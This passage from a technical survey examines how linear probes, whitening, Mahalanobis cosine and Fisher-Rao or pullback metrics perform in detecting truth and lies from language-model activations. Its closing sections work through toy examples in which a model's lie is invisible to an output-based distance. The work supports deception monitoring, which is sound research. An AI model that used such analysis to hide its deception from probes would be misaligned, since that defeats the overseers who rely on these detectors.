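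The last column shows that the best probes steered much less well than the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared them using pushes that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. This result is expected from the earlier example, where an unrelated feature overlaps with truth. As λ shrinks, the corrected direction approaches (1, −1), which in that example is the best direction for reading truth but not for changing it.

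*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap in detecting hallucinations. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.834 and penalized logistic regression had 0.952. The paper attributes the gap to the penalty, which suppresses noise in thousands of uninformative dimensions. But it also reports that the difference of means recovers 78 percent of the above-chance performance of logistic regression without a penalty, which implies that unpenalized regression has an AUROC of about 0.93. Since logistic regression closes most of the gap without a penalty, its adjustment for the covariance is the likelier explanation.

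Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, probably because they had already reduced the activations to eight dimensions, which removed most of the variation that the correction would have suppressed.

These gains apply to new questions from the dataset that supplied the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker did not test whether their directions work on other truth datasets, and none of the answers was a lie by the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports preliminary tests of transfer on Llama-3.3-70B, which compared the difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (the statistical name for the corrected probe). Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, had the highest average AUROC when trained on one kind of truth and tested on another, so the explicit correction gave no advantage in transfer.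 The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression, because the researchers had already used it to choose the layers.

### Features with high variance

Most researchers train logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty depends on the metric. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite it in whitened coordinates. Let σₖ² be the variance of the activations along their kth main direction, and let vₖ be the probe's weight on that direction after whitening. Then

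|w|² = v₁²/σ₁² + v₂²/σ₂² + …

so a given vₖ costs less when the variance is high. In the worked example, suppose a change of one standard deviation in a coordinate should change the score by 1. For the first coordinate, this takes a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the penalty. For the second, it takes a weight of 1 and adds 1. When both features fit the training data about equally well, a penalized probe therefore relies mostly on the one with high variance. The widest-gap hyperplane has the same preference. Whitening the activations before training sets every variance to 1 and removes it.

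The preference is harmful when a high-variance feature accompanies the label in training but not elsewhere. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three benchmarks with such features. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most photographs show the bird against a matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the data than the men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain a negation word.

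On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, by 13.5 percentage points. Accuracy was also 23.6 points higher than with rescaling each coordinate separately, which leaves correlations in place. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding it to three existing remedies for misleading features produced improvements only on Waterbirds and lowered one MultiNLI result by 0.8 points.

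None of these benchmarks concerns truth. MultiNLI comes closest, because its misleading feature is a word like "not", which also reverses the predictions of truth probes trained on affirmative statements. The correction did not improve results on MultiNLI, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting it to help truth probes. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need it for the task.

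Whether whitening would help a truth probe depends on how much of the variation in activations comes from truth. In Marks and Tegmark's tightly controlled datasets, true and false statements separate along the two directions of highest variance. A regularisation penalty favours high-variance directions, so it helps the probe find truth there, and whitening would remove that advantage. In the more varied data of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, true and false statements are mixed together along the highest-variance directions, so the penalty hinders the probe. Even then, whitening might not be the best remedy, because it gives more influence to low-variance directions, and the deception probe that Yoo and Skapars improved used only high-variance ones.

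Those low-variance directions can be mostly noise. When the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, the measured variance is nearly zero in some directions by chance. Whitening then magnifies these directions enormously, and the probe can use them to fit the training labels. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, whitening with the measured covariance did poorly when the data had about 1,000 noise dimensions. Holstege and colleagues therefore usually correct the measured variances with a standard method called shrinkage, although it made no significant difference on the three benchmarks. The λ in Sadeghi and Becker's formula serves the same purpose. Truth probes need such a correction because their training sets often contain a few hundred or a few thousand statements for thousands of dimensions.

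### Why probes at right angles can agree

The covariance can also help in comparing probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* defines the Mahalanobis cosine between two weight vectors u and w as

cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / (√(uᵀΣu) √(wᵀΣw))

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together. The formula contains Σ instead of Σ⁻¹ because it compares weights rather than activations. If whitening shrinks a coordinate, its weight must grow to keep the scores the same. Put more simply, this cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the worked example, the plain and corrected probes have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, which makes them look similar, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.22.

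For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared a probe trained on one with a probe trained on the other. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset almost perfectly, with a linear fit giving an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, even though a probe trained on definitional truths reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. This is another reason not to treat low ordinary cosines, such as those Azizian and colleagues reported, as evidence of separate truth signals, though it does not affect the transfer failures they measured directly.

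Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test in eight settings, including other layers, other models, and tasks unrelated to truth. R² was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.06 and 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. In the original setting, discarding the correlations between coordinates and keeping only their variances lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.44, so rescaling each coordinate separately is not enough.

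They also explain the straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores that the first probe gives to the two classes, in standard deviations within a class. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the probe trained on the test dataset separates the classes very well, the cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise steadily around s = 0 and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

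AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 cos_Σ

At a cosine of 0.5, for example, the line gives 0.78 and the exact formulas give 0.79. The cosine is a correlation, which makes this result less surprising. If the second probe's scores almost reproduce the labels, agreeing with those scores is nearly the same as predicting the labels.

The Mahalanobis cosine explains how well a probe transfers to a new kind of lie, but it does not detect lies. Computing it requires a second probe trained on the new kind of lie, and that probe can itself be used as the detector. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the second probe's direction with an unsupervised method such as CCS, but they have not tested this. The relationship between the cosine and transfer is also weaker when the second probe is a difference of means (R² = 0.79).

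Their data illustrate how badly a covariance estimate can go wrong in so many dimensions. They estimate Mahalanobis distances of 22 to more than 2,700 between true and false examples, although a distance of 4 would allow almost perfect separation. They computed these distances on the same examples they used to estimate the means and covariance, and they had fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimates probably reflect overfitting.

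### The same distance from information geometry

For bell-curve classes with equal covariance, information geometry leads to the same distance. Take the family of all Gaussian distributions (the formal name for bell curves) with one fixed covariance Σ, so that only the mean μ varies. The Fisher-Rao metric measures a small step r in the mean by how much it changes the log-probability of typical data:

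length² = average of [rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)]² = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

The average is over activations h drawn from the distribution itself, so (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ averages to Σ. The result does not depend on μ, so the metric is the same everywhere and the space is flat. The Fisher-Rao distance between the two classes is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between their means. Classifying each activation by the nearer mean in this metric gives the corrected linear probe again, so in this case information geometry does not produce a new detector.

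This equality holds only within a family of distributions with fixed covariance. If the covariance can vary, the shortest path between two distributions passes through wider ones, because a shift in the mean is harder to detect when the spread is large. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, this reduces the distance from 2 to about 1.86. The family with varying covariance has intrinsic curvature, but the best boundary between the two classes is still a single threshold halfway between their means. Curvature in a space of distributions therefore doesn't imply a curved boundary between activations.

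Unequal covariances curve the boundary between true and false statements because they leave a quadratic term in the best score. Suppose activations for true statements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one dimension, and those for false statements have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An activation between −2.57 and 1.24 is then more likely to come from a true statement, and one outside that range from a false one. A quadratic classifier can apply this rule by comparing the two probability densities at each activation, without any Fisher-Rao distance. That distance couldn't replace the comparison, because it measures how far apart two whole distributions are and doesn't score single activations. For information geometry to offer more than these standard classifiers, its metric would have to come from something other than the spread of the activations, such as the model's own predictions.

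## What distance does information geometry define on activations?

The last step of a language model turns an activation into a probability for every possible next token. Information geometry can measure the distance between two activations by comparing these probabilities. Two activations are then close if they produce nearly the same probabilities, even if the Euclidean distance between them is large.

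### From KL divergence to the Fisher-Rao metric

The usual measure of how much two predictions differ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p and q give token a the probabilities pₐ and qₐ, then

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of pₐ log(pₐ/qₐ)

The KL divergence between two predictions is zero only if they are identical. Minimizing the standard next-token loss in training is the same as minimizing the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the next token and the model's prediction, as Zhang (2025) explains in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*.

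KL divergence is not a distance, because it depends on the order of p and q. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 and q gives them 0.73 and 0.27, KL(p‖q) is 0.120 and KL(q‖p) is 0.111. For small changes the order hardly matters. If each pₐ changes by a small amount εₐ, the divergence in either direction is about half of

length² = sum over tokens of εₐ²/pₐ

The Fisher-Rao metric uses this sum as the squared length of the step. Dividing by pₐ means that the same change in probability adds more length when a token is rare. With two possible tokens, a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about four times as long as a rise from 50 to 51 percent, and it takes fewer samples to detect.

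For predictions that are further apart, the distance is the total length of the small steps along the shortest path. A change of variables gives the answer. Let xₐ = 2√pₐ. A change of εₐ in pₐ then changes xₐ by εₐ/√pₐ, so the Fisher-Rao length of a step is its ordinary Euclidean length in the new variables. The probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of the xₐ add up to 4, and all possible predictions lie on a sphere of radius 2. The distance between two of them is the length of an arc on this sphere:

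d(p, q) = 2 arccos(sum over tokens of √(pₐqₐ))

The largest distance is π, reached when no token has nonzero probability under both predictions. With a vocabulary of three or more tokens, the sphere has intrinsic curvature, whereas the space of Gaussian distributions with a fixed covariance is flat.

### Why this metric and not another

Suppose every time a model writes "Yes", someone tosses a fair coin and puts the word in capitals if it lands heads. The coin carries no information about the model, so it should not make two models easier or harder to tell apart. The toss splits an outcome of probability p into two outcomes of probability p/2, and a change of ε in its probability into two changes of ε/2. The contribution to the squared Fisher-Rao length stays the same, since 2(ε/2)²/(p/2) = ε²/p, but the contribution to the squared Euclidean length halves, since 2(ε/2)² = ε²/2.

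N. N. Chentsov proved that the Fisher-Rao metric is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that no such split can change. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, sketches the proof. When all outcomes are equally likely, the symmetry between them means the metric must be a multiple of the Euclidean metric. Splitting outcomes then fixes the metric at every distribution whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers, and continuity extends the result to all other distributions.

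The theorem determines how to compare two probability distributions, but whether the next-token distribution is the right basis for comparing two activations depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### Carrying the metric back to an activation

Let z be the activation after the last layer. The model has an output vector uₐ for each token and computes the token's logit, or score, as uₐ·z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

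pₐ = exp(uₐ·z) / (sum over all tokens b of exp(u_b·z))

If z moves by a step s, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is exactly

KL = log(average of exp[s·(uₐ − ū)])

The average is over tokens drawn from the old prediction, and ū is the average output vector under that prediction. For a small number x, exp(x) is about 1 + x + x²/2. The middle term averages to zero here, which leaves

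KL ≈ ½ · average of [s·(uₐ − ū)]² = ½ sᵀHs

where H is the covariance of the output vectors under the current prediction. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the same matrix. The quantity sᵀHs is the variance of the changes in the logits. A step that raises every logit equally has length zero, because it leaves the probabilities as they were.

Most work on truth uses activations from earlier layers. A small step δ in such an activation h changes the final activation by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates of change for the layers in between. Replacing s with Jδ gives

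KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric, and the step δ has length √(δᵀGδ). G follows from the model's weights and needs no fitting, unlike the metric that Raval and colleagues learned with autoencoders. Both J and H depend on the activation, so G changes from point to point.

Picozzi tested the approximation on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The actual KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the approximate value, with a median ratio of 1.000. The test used deliberately small steps. Measuring the distance between activations further apart requires adding up lengths along a path. The result can't be less than d(p, q), because every path through activation space is also a path through predictions.

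### A model with two tokens

Suppose a model can only reply "true" or "false", and its activation is a single number x, the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". The probability of "true" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), H is p(1 − p), and the length of the step from x₀ to x₁ is

2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

| Step in x | Probability of "true" | Euclidean length | Fisher-Rao length | KL divergence | ½ · H · step² |
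|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.982 to 0.993 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.0066 | 0.0088 |

The first step is more than four times as long as the second, because it changes the prediction much more. The quadratic approximation is 4 percent too high for the first step and 35 percent too high for the second, so a step of one logit is not always small enough for the approximation to be accurate.

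This space is not curved, although its metric varies. Measuring position by the angle 2 arcsin √p instead of x makes the metric constant.

Now add a second coordinate y that no later layer uses. An activation is then h = (x, y), and J is the row (1, 0), because only x reaches the output. The metric becomes

G = diag(p(1 − p), 0)

A step of 100 along y has a Euclidean length of 100 and a Fisher length of zero. If true and false statements differed only in y, a linear probe could separate them perfectly, yet the Fisher distance between them would be zero. G is not strictly a metric here, because a metric gives every nonzero step a positive length. Mabrok therefore has to assume that every direction along the surface of activations affects the output.

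Real models have many directions that are nearly as short. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The squared length of a unit step fell by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred main directions. By one measure, between 2 and 17 percent of the directions mattered, depending on the layer. By the same measure, less than 0.2 percent of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B mattered at early and middle layers, or about eight directions. That estimate used an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded 1.2 percent.

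The better reason to call this metric non-Euclidean is that softmax predictions have curvature when there are three or more tokens. Wang and colleagues call it "strongly non-Euclidean" because it is so uneven, but a flat metric can be just as uneven.

### A fixed metric from the output vectors

An earlier proposal, the causal inner product, also takes its metric from the output vectors but uses the same metric at every activation. Park, Choe and Veitch introduced it in 2024 and designed it to put concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. Applied to final activations, it measures a step s by sᵀCs, where C is the covariance of the output vectors with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. C is what H would be if the model gave every token the same probability, so the causal inner product amounts to using the Fisher metric from that one prediction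 everywhere.

In the two-token model, C is 0.25, so the steps from 0 to 1 and from 4 to 5 both have length 0.5. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, criticizes the earlier approach for this reason. Under the causal inner product, adding the "male to female" direction might change the difference between the logits of "king" and "queen" but not the difference between those of "king" and "King". However, the same change in a logit difference can change the probabilities a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other logits.

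### Two kinds of straight line

Softmax gives every prediction two sets of coordinates, the final activation z and the average output vector ū, which Park and colleagues call the dual coordinate. When H has no direction of length zero, each determines the other. In the two-token model, with output vectors 1 and 0, z is the logit x and ū is the probability p.

A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other. Suppose one context makes "Paris" likely and another makes "Berlin" likely, and consider the prediction halfway between them.

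| Token | First context | Second context | Halfway in z | Halfway in ū |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "Berlin" | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Averaging the activations averages the logits, which favours tokens that are plausible in both contexts. "The" becomes the most probable token, although it wasn't the most probable in either context. Averaging in the dual coordinates mixes the two predictions equally. Park and colleagues compare the first to AND and the second to OR. They found the same difference in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway in z between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

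In a real model, the second midpoint may not be an exact mixture of the two original predictions. Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens but activations with only a few thousand dimensions, so it can't produce every distribution over those tokens. Among the distributions it can produce, the midpoint is the one whose average output vector is halfway between those of the two original predictions. This distribution also minimizes the average KL divergence from the two predictions.

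Park and colleagues follow a convention in information geometry and call both kinds of line geodesics, although neither is generally the shortest path in the Fisher-Rao metric. They follow the same convention in calling the geometry "dually flat", which means that each kind of line is straight in its own coordinates. The metric can still have intrinsic curvature.

### Where a probe vector belongs

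A common way to steer a model is to add the weights w of a linear probe to an activation. Park and colleagues argue that this confuses two kinds of vector. The weights turn an activation into a score, as the output vectors do, so w is the same kind of vector as ū, not z.

The effect of adding a probe's weights to an activation depends on the units, even when the model and the probe's scores stay the same. Suppose an activation is (x, y) and a probe has weights w = (1, 1). Adding w moves the activation by 1 along both x and y. If x is recorded in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, and the weights must become (0.1, 1) to keep every score the same. Adding these new weights moves the activation by only 0.01 in the original units of x, but still by 1 along y. Output vectors change with the units in the same way as probe weights, so adding w to ū gives the same result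 in any units.

The argument doesn't apply to a difference of means, which is a step from one activation to another and so belongs with z. This may be one reason, along with the overlap between truth and unrelated features described earlier, that the difference of means steered LLaMA-7B better than probe weights did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Dual steering and its theorem

Park and colleagues' alternative, dual steering, adds the probe weights in the dual coordinates:

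new ū = old ū + t·w

where t sets the strength. For a small step, the activation has to change by a vector s that satisfies Hs = εw, so s = εH⁻¹w. The covariance correction in the previous section turned a difference between activations into probe weights by multiplying it by Σ⁻¹. Dual steering goes the other way and turns probe weights into a change of activation.

They prove that if one of the final activations with a chosen probe score c changes the model's prediction least, as measured by the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one, then dual steering leads to it. At this minimum, no small movement that keeps the score at c can reduce the divergence. The rate at which the divergence changes with z is the new ū minus the old ū, so this difference must be at right angles to every such movement, which makes it a multiple of w.

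A second part of the theorem says that dual steering also disturbs unrelated predictions as little as possible. It needs two further assumptions. One is that the probe's score alone determines the probability of the concept, everywhere in activation space. The other is that the vocabulary contains pairs such as "father" and "mother", that every pair divides its probability in the same proportion, and that all other tokens, such as "friend", are neutral. The total divergence then splits into

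KL = (old probability of all pairs) × (KL within the pairs) + (KL for everything else)

At a fixed probe score, the first term is constant, so minimizing the total also minimizes the second term. Ideally, probability moves from "father" to "mother" and the probability of "friend" stays the same.

H is often nearly singular. If a model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation between male and female words, and the equation for s has no solution. Park and colleagues therefore replace H with H + αI, with α = 0.005, and recompute it at every step. The extra term brings back some dependence on coordinates, which Picozzi measured in Pythia-410M using a similar correction. After a change of coordinates, converting the extra term along with everything else gave almost exactly the same steering direction, but using a new identity matrix instead changed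 the direction by a median of 123 percent of its length.

### What dual steering changed in Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-3-4B with four concepts. Three change a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and the fourth changes English words to French. They built more than 300 token pairs and chose contexts from web text where the three most probable next tokens belonged to the relevant pairs and had a total probability of at least 0.7. They computed each probe as a difference of means, using either the activations or the dual coordinates.

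One context ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which the model would continue with a verb such as "maintain" or "operate". Dual steering moved probability directly to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering also reached the target, but on the way it gave substantial probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Averaged over test contexts, at the same probability of the target concept, dual steering kept more probability on the pairs and changed the other predictions and their ranking less.

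Ordinary steering came close in some cases. It kept the probability of the pairs steady and the divergence low for several concepts when it used the difference of means between activations, although the ranking of other tokens could still change. We would expect this if that vector already belongs to the same space as the activations.

The theorem's first additional assumption did not hold in the experiment. At a given probe score, activations produced by dual steering usually had a lower probability of the target concept than activations from real text, so the score didn't fully determine the concept. Dual steering still had fewer side effects.

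The method starts from a linear probe and does not improve it. Park and colleagues assume someone has already found a good probe, and say it is unclear what makes a probe ideal. None of their concepts involves truth. They leave the geometry of earlier layers to future work.

### Same behaviour, different activations

Picozzi argues more broadly against using Euclidean distance between activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer can greatly change the Euclidean distances between them, but every prediction and all pullback Fisher lengths stay the same. As shown earlier, linear probe scores can also stay the same, so the objection does not affect the claim that truth is linearly readable.

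Picozzi then tested whether different models rank pairs of sentence openings from near to far in the same order. The test gave the same 200 openings to ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. For each pair of openings, Picozzi computed the distance between a model's two predictions, d(p, q), and the cosine distance between its two activations. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for predictions, 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations.

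These figures show that models agree more in what they predict than in how they arrange their activations. This is not very surprising, because training pushes all of them towards the same predictions but not towards the same coordinates. The figures are also only weak evidence for the Fisher-Rao metric in particular, since most of the agreement comes from comparing predictions, whichever metric is used. When Picozzi varied only the measure of distance between predictions, the correlation was 0.952 for Fisher-Rao distance and 0.892 for Euclidean distance between the probabilities.

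### Interventions with fewer side effects

The pullback metric also gives a recipe for steering at earlier layers. Let q now be the vector of rates at which some objective, such as the log odds of one answer over another, changes with the activation. Among all small steps that change the objective by an amount b, the one that disturbs the prediction least is

δ = b·G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Euclidean steering moves along q instead. Suppose both coordinates of an activation affect the objective equally, so q = (1, 1), but the first affects the prediction much more, with G = diag(100, 1). To change the objective by 0.1, Euclidean steering moves by (0.05, 0.05), which produces a KL divergence of about 0.126. The recipe moves by about (0.001, 0.099), which produces a divergence of about 0.005. The two steps would be identical if G assigned the same length to every direction.

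Wang and colleagues used this recipe to change verb forms in three models. For the same change in verb form, the alternatives disturbed unrelated predictions more than this recipe did. The table shows the median ratios, which for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Model | Five published steering methods | Same procedure with a Euclidean metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 to 6.52 | 1.30 |
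| Llama-3-8B | 2.20 to 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.77 to 3.61 | 2.45 |

The last column isolates the effect of the metric, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. This effect is smaller than most of the differences from published methods, which also compute their steering directions differently. About three-quarters of the way through the layers of the two larger models, the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer statistically significant. G is more even there, so the metric has less to correct.

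Picozzi made much smaller interventions than Wang and colleagues and found larger gains. Across 11 models, Euclidean steering disturbed other predictions more than the recipe did, by a factor of about 12 at a quarter of the model's depth and about 7 at three-quarters. The unevenness of G predicted the size of the gain well, with a median ratio of measured to predicted gain of 0.967. The measured gain fell further below the prediction as the interventions grew, which may partly explain the smaller gains Wang and colleagues found.

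Picozzi also steered two small chat models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, to prefer a true statement about a capital city to a false one. For the same average change in that preference, the recipe disturbed other predictions 30 to 190 times less than Euclidean steering did. When the objective was resisting sycophancy, it disturbed them 8 to 74 times less.

In another experiment, Picozzi computed one change to the activations from four prompts and tested it on eight new ones, in four models. The objectives were again truth and resistance to sycophancy. The change moved the average preference in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. Text that should have stayed the same changed about three to six times less than with Euclidean steering. But the effects on the new prompts could be very small, and the weakest raised the odds of the preferred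 answer by only 1.3 percent.

Both experiments steer the model toward the truth, and the researcher has to specify which answer is true before computing the step. They therefore don't show whether the metric can help identify a model's false statements. A classification test by Picozzi is closer to detection, but its labels are topics. The test describes each prompt by the Fisher-Rao distances between the model's prediction for that prompt and its predictions for 40 reference prompts. A linear classifier trained on these distances identified which of eight topics a prompt belonged to with 72 percent accuracy in the same model and 66 percent in other models, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

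## Would an information-geometric distance make lie detection more reliable?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence is indirect. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that compares a Fisher-Rao or pullback distance with a linear probe, either on true and false statements or on lies.

### The nearest tests

Manson's study of evasive replies comes closest to using an information-geometric distance. It measures the path of an activation with the metric UᵀU, where the rows of U are the model's output vectors. This metric weights every token equally, however improbable, and doesn't subtract the average output vector. A step that raises all logits equally therefore has a positive length, although it changes no probabilities and its Fisher length is zero. Manson also used the same matrix at every layer, without accounting for the layers between that layer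 and the output.

With Llama's deceptive script, the surface areas for different types of reply were 1.02 standard deviations apart. That would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.76 if the scores were normally distributed, but Manson's were not. With Gemma's deceptive script, the judges agreed on 61 replies and gave them all the same label, so there was no second group to compare them with. Manson did not train a linear probe on either set of replies.

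Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, did compare a geometric detector with probes. It looks for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, using the cost of moving that step to the cloud of correct steps. For a single step z, this cost simplifies to

(z − μ)ᵀA(z − μ) + constant

where μ is the average correct step and A is a fixed matrix, so the underlying space is flat. The detector beat probes on data like its training data. However, one version must be told which steps are correct, which makes it useless in practice. The other version needs no such labels, but its performance collapsed on new models and datasets.

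*Igeood* (2022) uses the Fisher-Rao distance, but to recognize inputs unlike a classifier's training data. In its motivating example, two groups have the same mean but different spreads, so a distance based only on means cannot tell them apart. A quadratic classifier can also use a difference in spread. However, Cho and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means.

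### Probes that read what the network does not use

One argument for an output-based metric, which Picozzi emphasizes, is that it does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. The choice of coordinates affects logistic regression when training penalizes large weights, as it usually does. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, whitening the activations before fitting lowered the AUROC of penalized logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790.

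A penalty on the probe's weights w based on the pullback Fisher metric G would be wᵀG⁻¹w, with a small term added to G to make it invertible. If that term transforms like G when the coordinates change, the penalty's value stays the same. With G = diag(0.1, 0.001), a weight of 1 on the first coordinate adds 10 to the penalty, and the same weight on the second adds 1,000. The probe would therefore favour directions that affect the output more. This proposal is an inference from the theory, and no published truth probe seems to use it.

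An information-geometric distance would be most useful if ordinary probes relied on directions that the network ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that some do. The title's "liars" are the probes, and none of the data concerns lying. The probes predict numbers using linear regression, with or without a penalty of λ|w|².

Their first testbed is a four-layer transformer trained on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, it must track the probability of each state. The researchers can compute the correct probabilities exactly, so they know what the network should output after any intervention. The second testbed is Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts such as "[name] was born in 19", where the target is the person's birth year. Here the intervention replaces the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction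 with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's.

Emneby and colleagues also searched directly for the direction (or the plane, in the small network) whose replacement changed the output most accurately. The last column gives the angle between each probe and that direction or plane.

| Network | Probe | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Variance along the probe | Angle |
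|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |

The unpenalized probes predicted their targets best but had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, intervening with them left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The direct search reduced the error to 6.4, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

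The formula for the weights explains why. Along a main direction of variation with variance σ² and covariance c with the target, a probe trained on n examples has the weight

c / (σ² + λ/n)

Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1. Across 8,000 examples, an unused direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically has a chance covariance with the target of about 0.00011. Without a penalty, dividing this by the direction's variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 1.1. A useful direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of only 0.25. A penalty of λ = 10,000, the value chosen for Llama, reduces the weights to 0.00009 and 0.19.

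Chance is not the only reason a probe can put most of its weight on a direction with almost no variance. The small transformer's data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error, but one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ still held 91.5 percent of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the source of the covariance behind this weight. The penalty also does not simply select the direction with the largest variance, since the penalized probe on Llama put little weight on that direction, whose variance was 25,570.

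A lie detector needs a probe that is accurate on new examples. On Llama, the penalized probe had a lower error than the unpenalized one (0.28 compared with 0.38). On the small transformer, the unpenalized probe's error was less than a tenth of the penalized one's (0.00043 compared with 0.0049), although its direction still had no effect on the output. Avoiding unused directions can therefore make a detector better or worse.

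The improvement on Llama also came from an ordinary Euclidean penalty, which most truth probes already have. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength based on the effect of interventions, and interventions on Llama became less accurate again when the penalty was too strong. Their theory covers regression on numbers, and they leave the logistic version for later work.

### Lies that leave no trace in the next token

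An output-based metric treats activations as close when they produce similar outputs. The main argument against using one for lie detection is that a lying model's output contradicts what the model represents as true, so the metric may shrink the difference that a detector needs.

In the earlier two-token model, x is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", and no later layer uses y. Suppose y records whether the statement is true.

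| Reply | Activation (x, y) | Euclidean distance from the first row | Fisher distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest "true" | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Lying "true" | (2, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Honest "false" | (−2, −1) | 4.47 | 1.73 |

The lie and the honest "true" are the same point in the Fisher metric, so no classifier based on that distance can tell them apart, but a linear probe on y could.

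The problem remains even if y slightly affects the output. Let G = diag(0.105, 0.0001), and suppose true and false statements in the training data differ on average by 2 in y and, by chance, by 0.5 in x. Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for x and 0.5 for y. Assigning each activation to the nearer class mean gives an AUROC of 0.98 with Euclidean distance but 0.57 with this metric, because the metric gives far more weight to x, which reflects the reply, than to y, which reflects the record.

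But this argument assumes that the record has no further effect. To lie on purpose, a model has to use what it represents as true, and at the layers where it does so, the pullback metric need not shrink the record. Suppose the logit is x = 2ry, where y is again +1 or −1 and r is +1 for an honest model and −1 for a lying one. A model that answers "true" honestly has (r, y) = (1, 1), and one that answers "true" as a lie has (−1, −1). Their predictions are identical, so comparing outputs still gives a distance of zero. But any continuous path between these two points passes through a point where r or y is zero, which makes x zero too. The shortest path in the pullback metric therefore takes x from 2 to 0 and back, and its length is 1.73.

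This favours pullback distance over simply comparing predictions. However, the same calculation gives a distance of 1.73 for all six pairs of the four cases (honest or lying, about a true or a false statement). The metric separates the cases, but honest replies are no closer to one another than to lies, so a detector would still need labels to group the cases by honesty.

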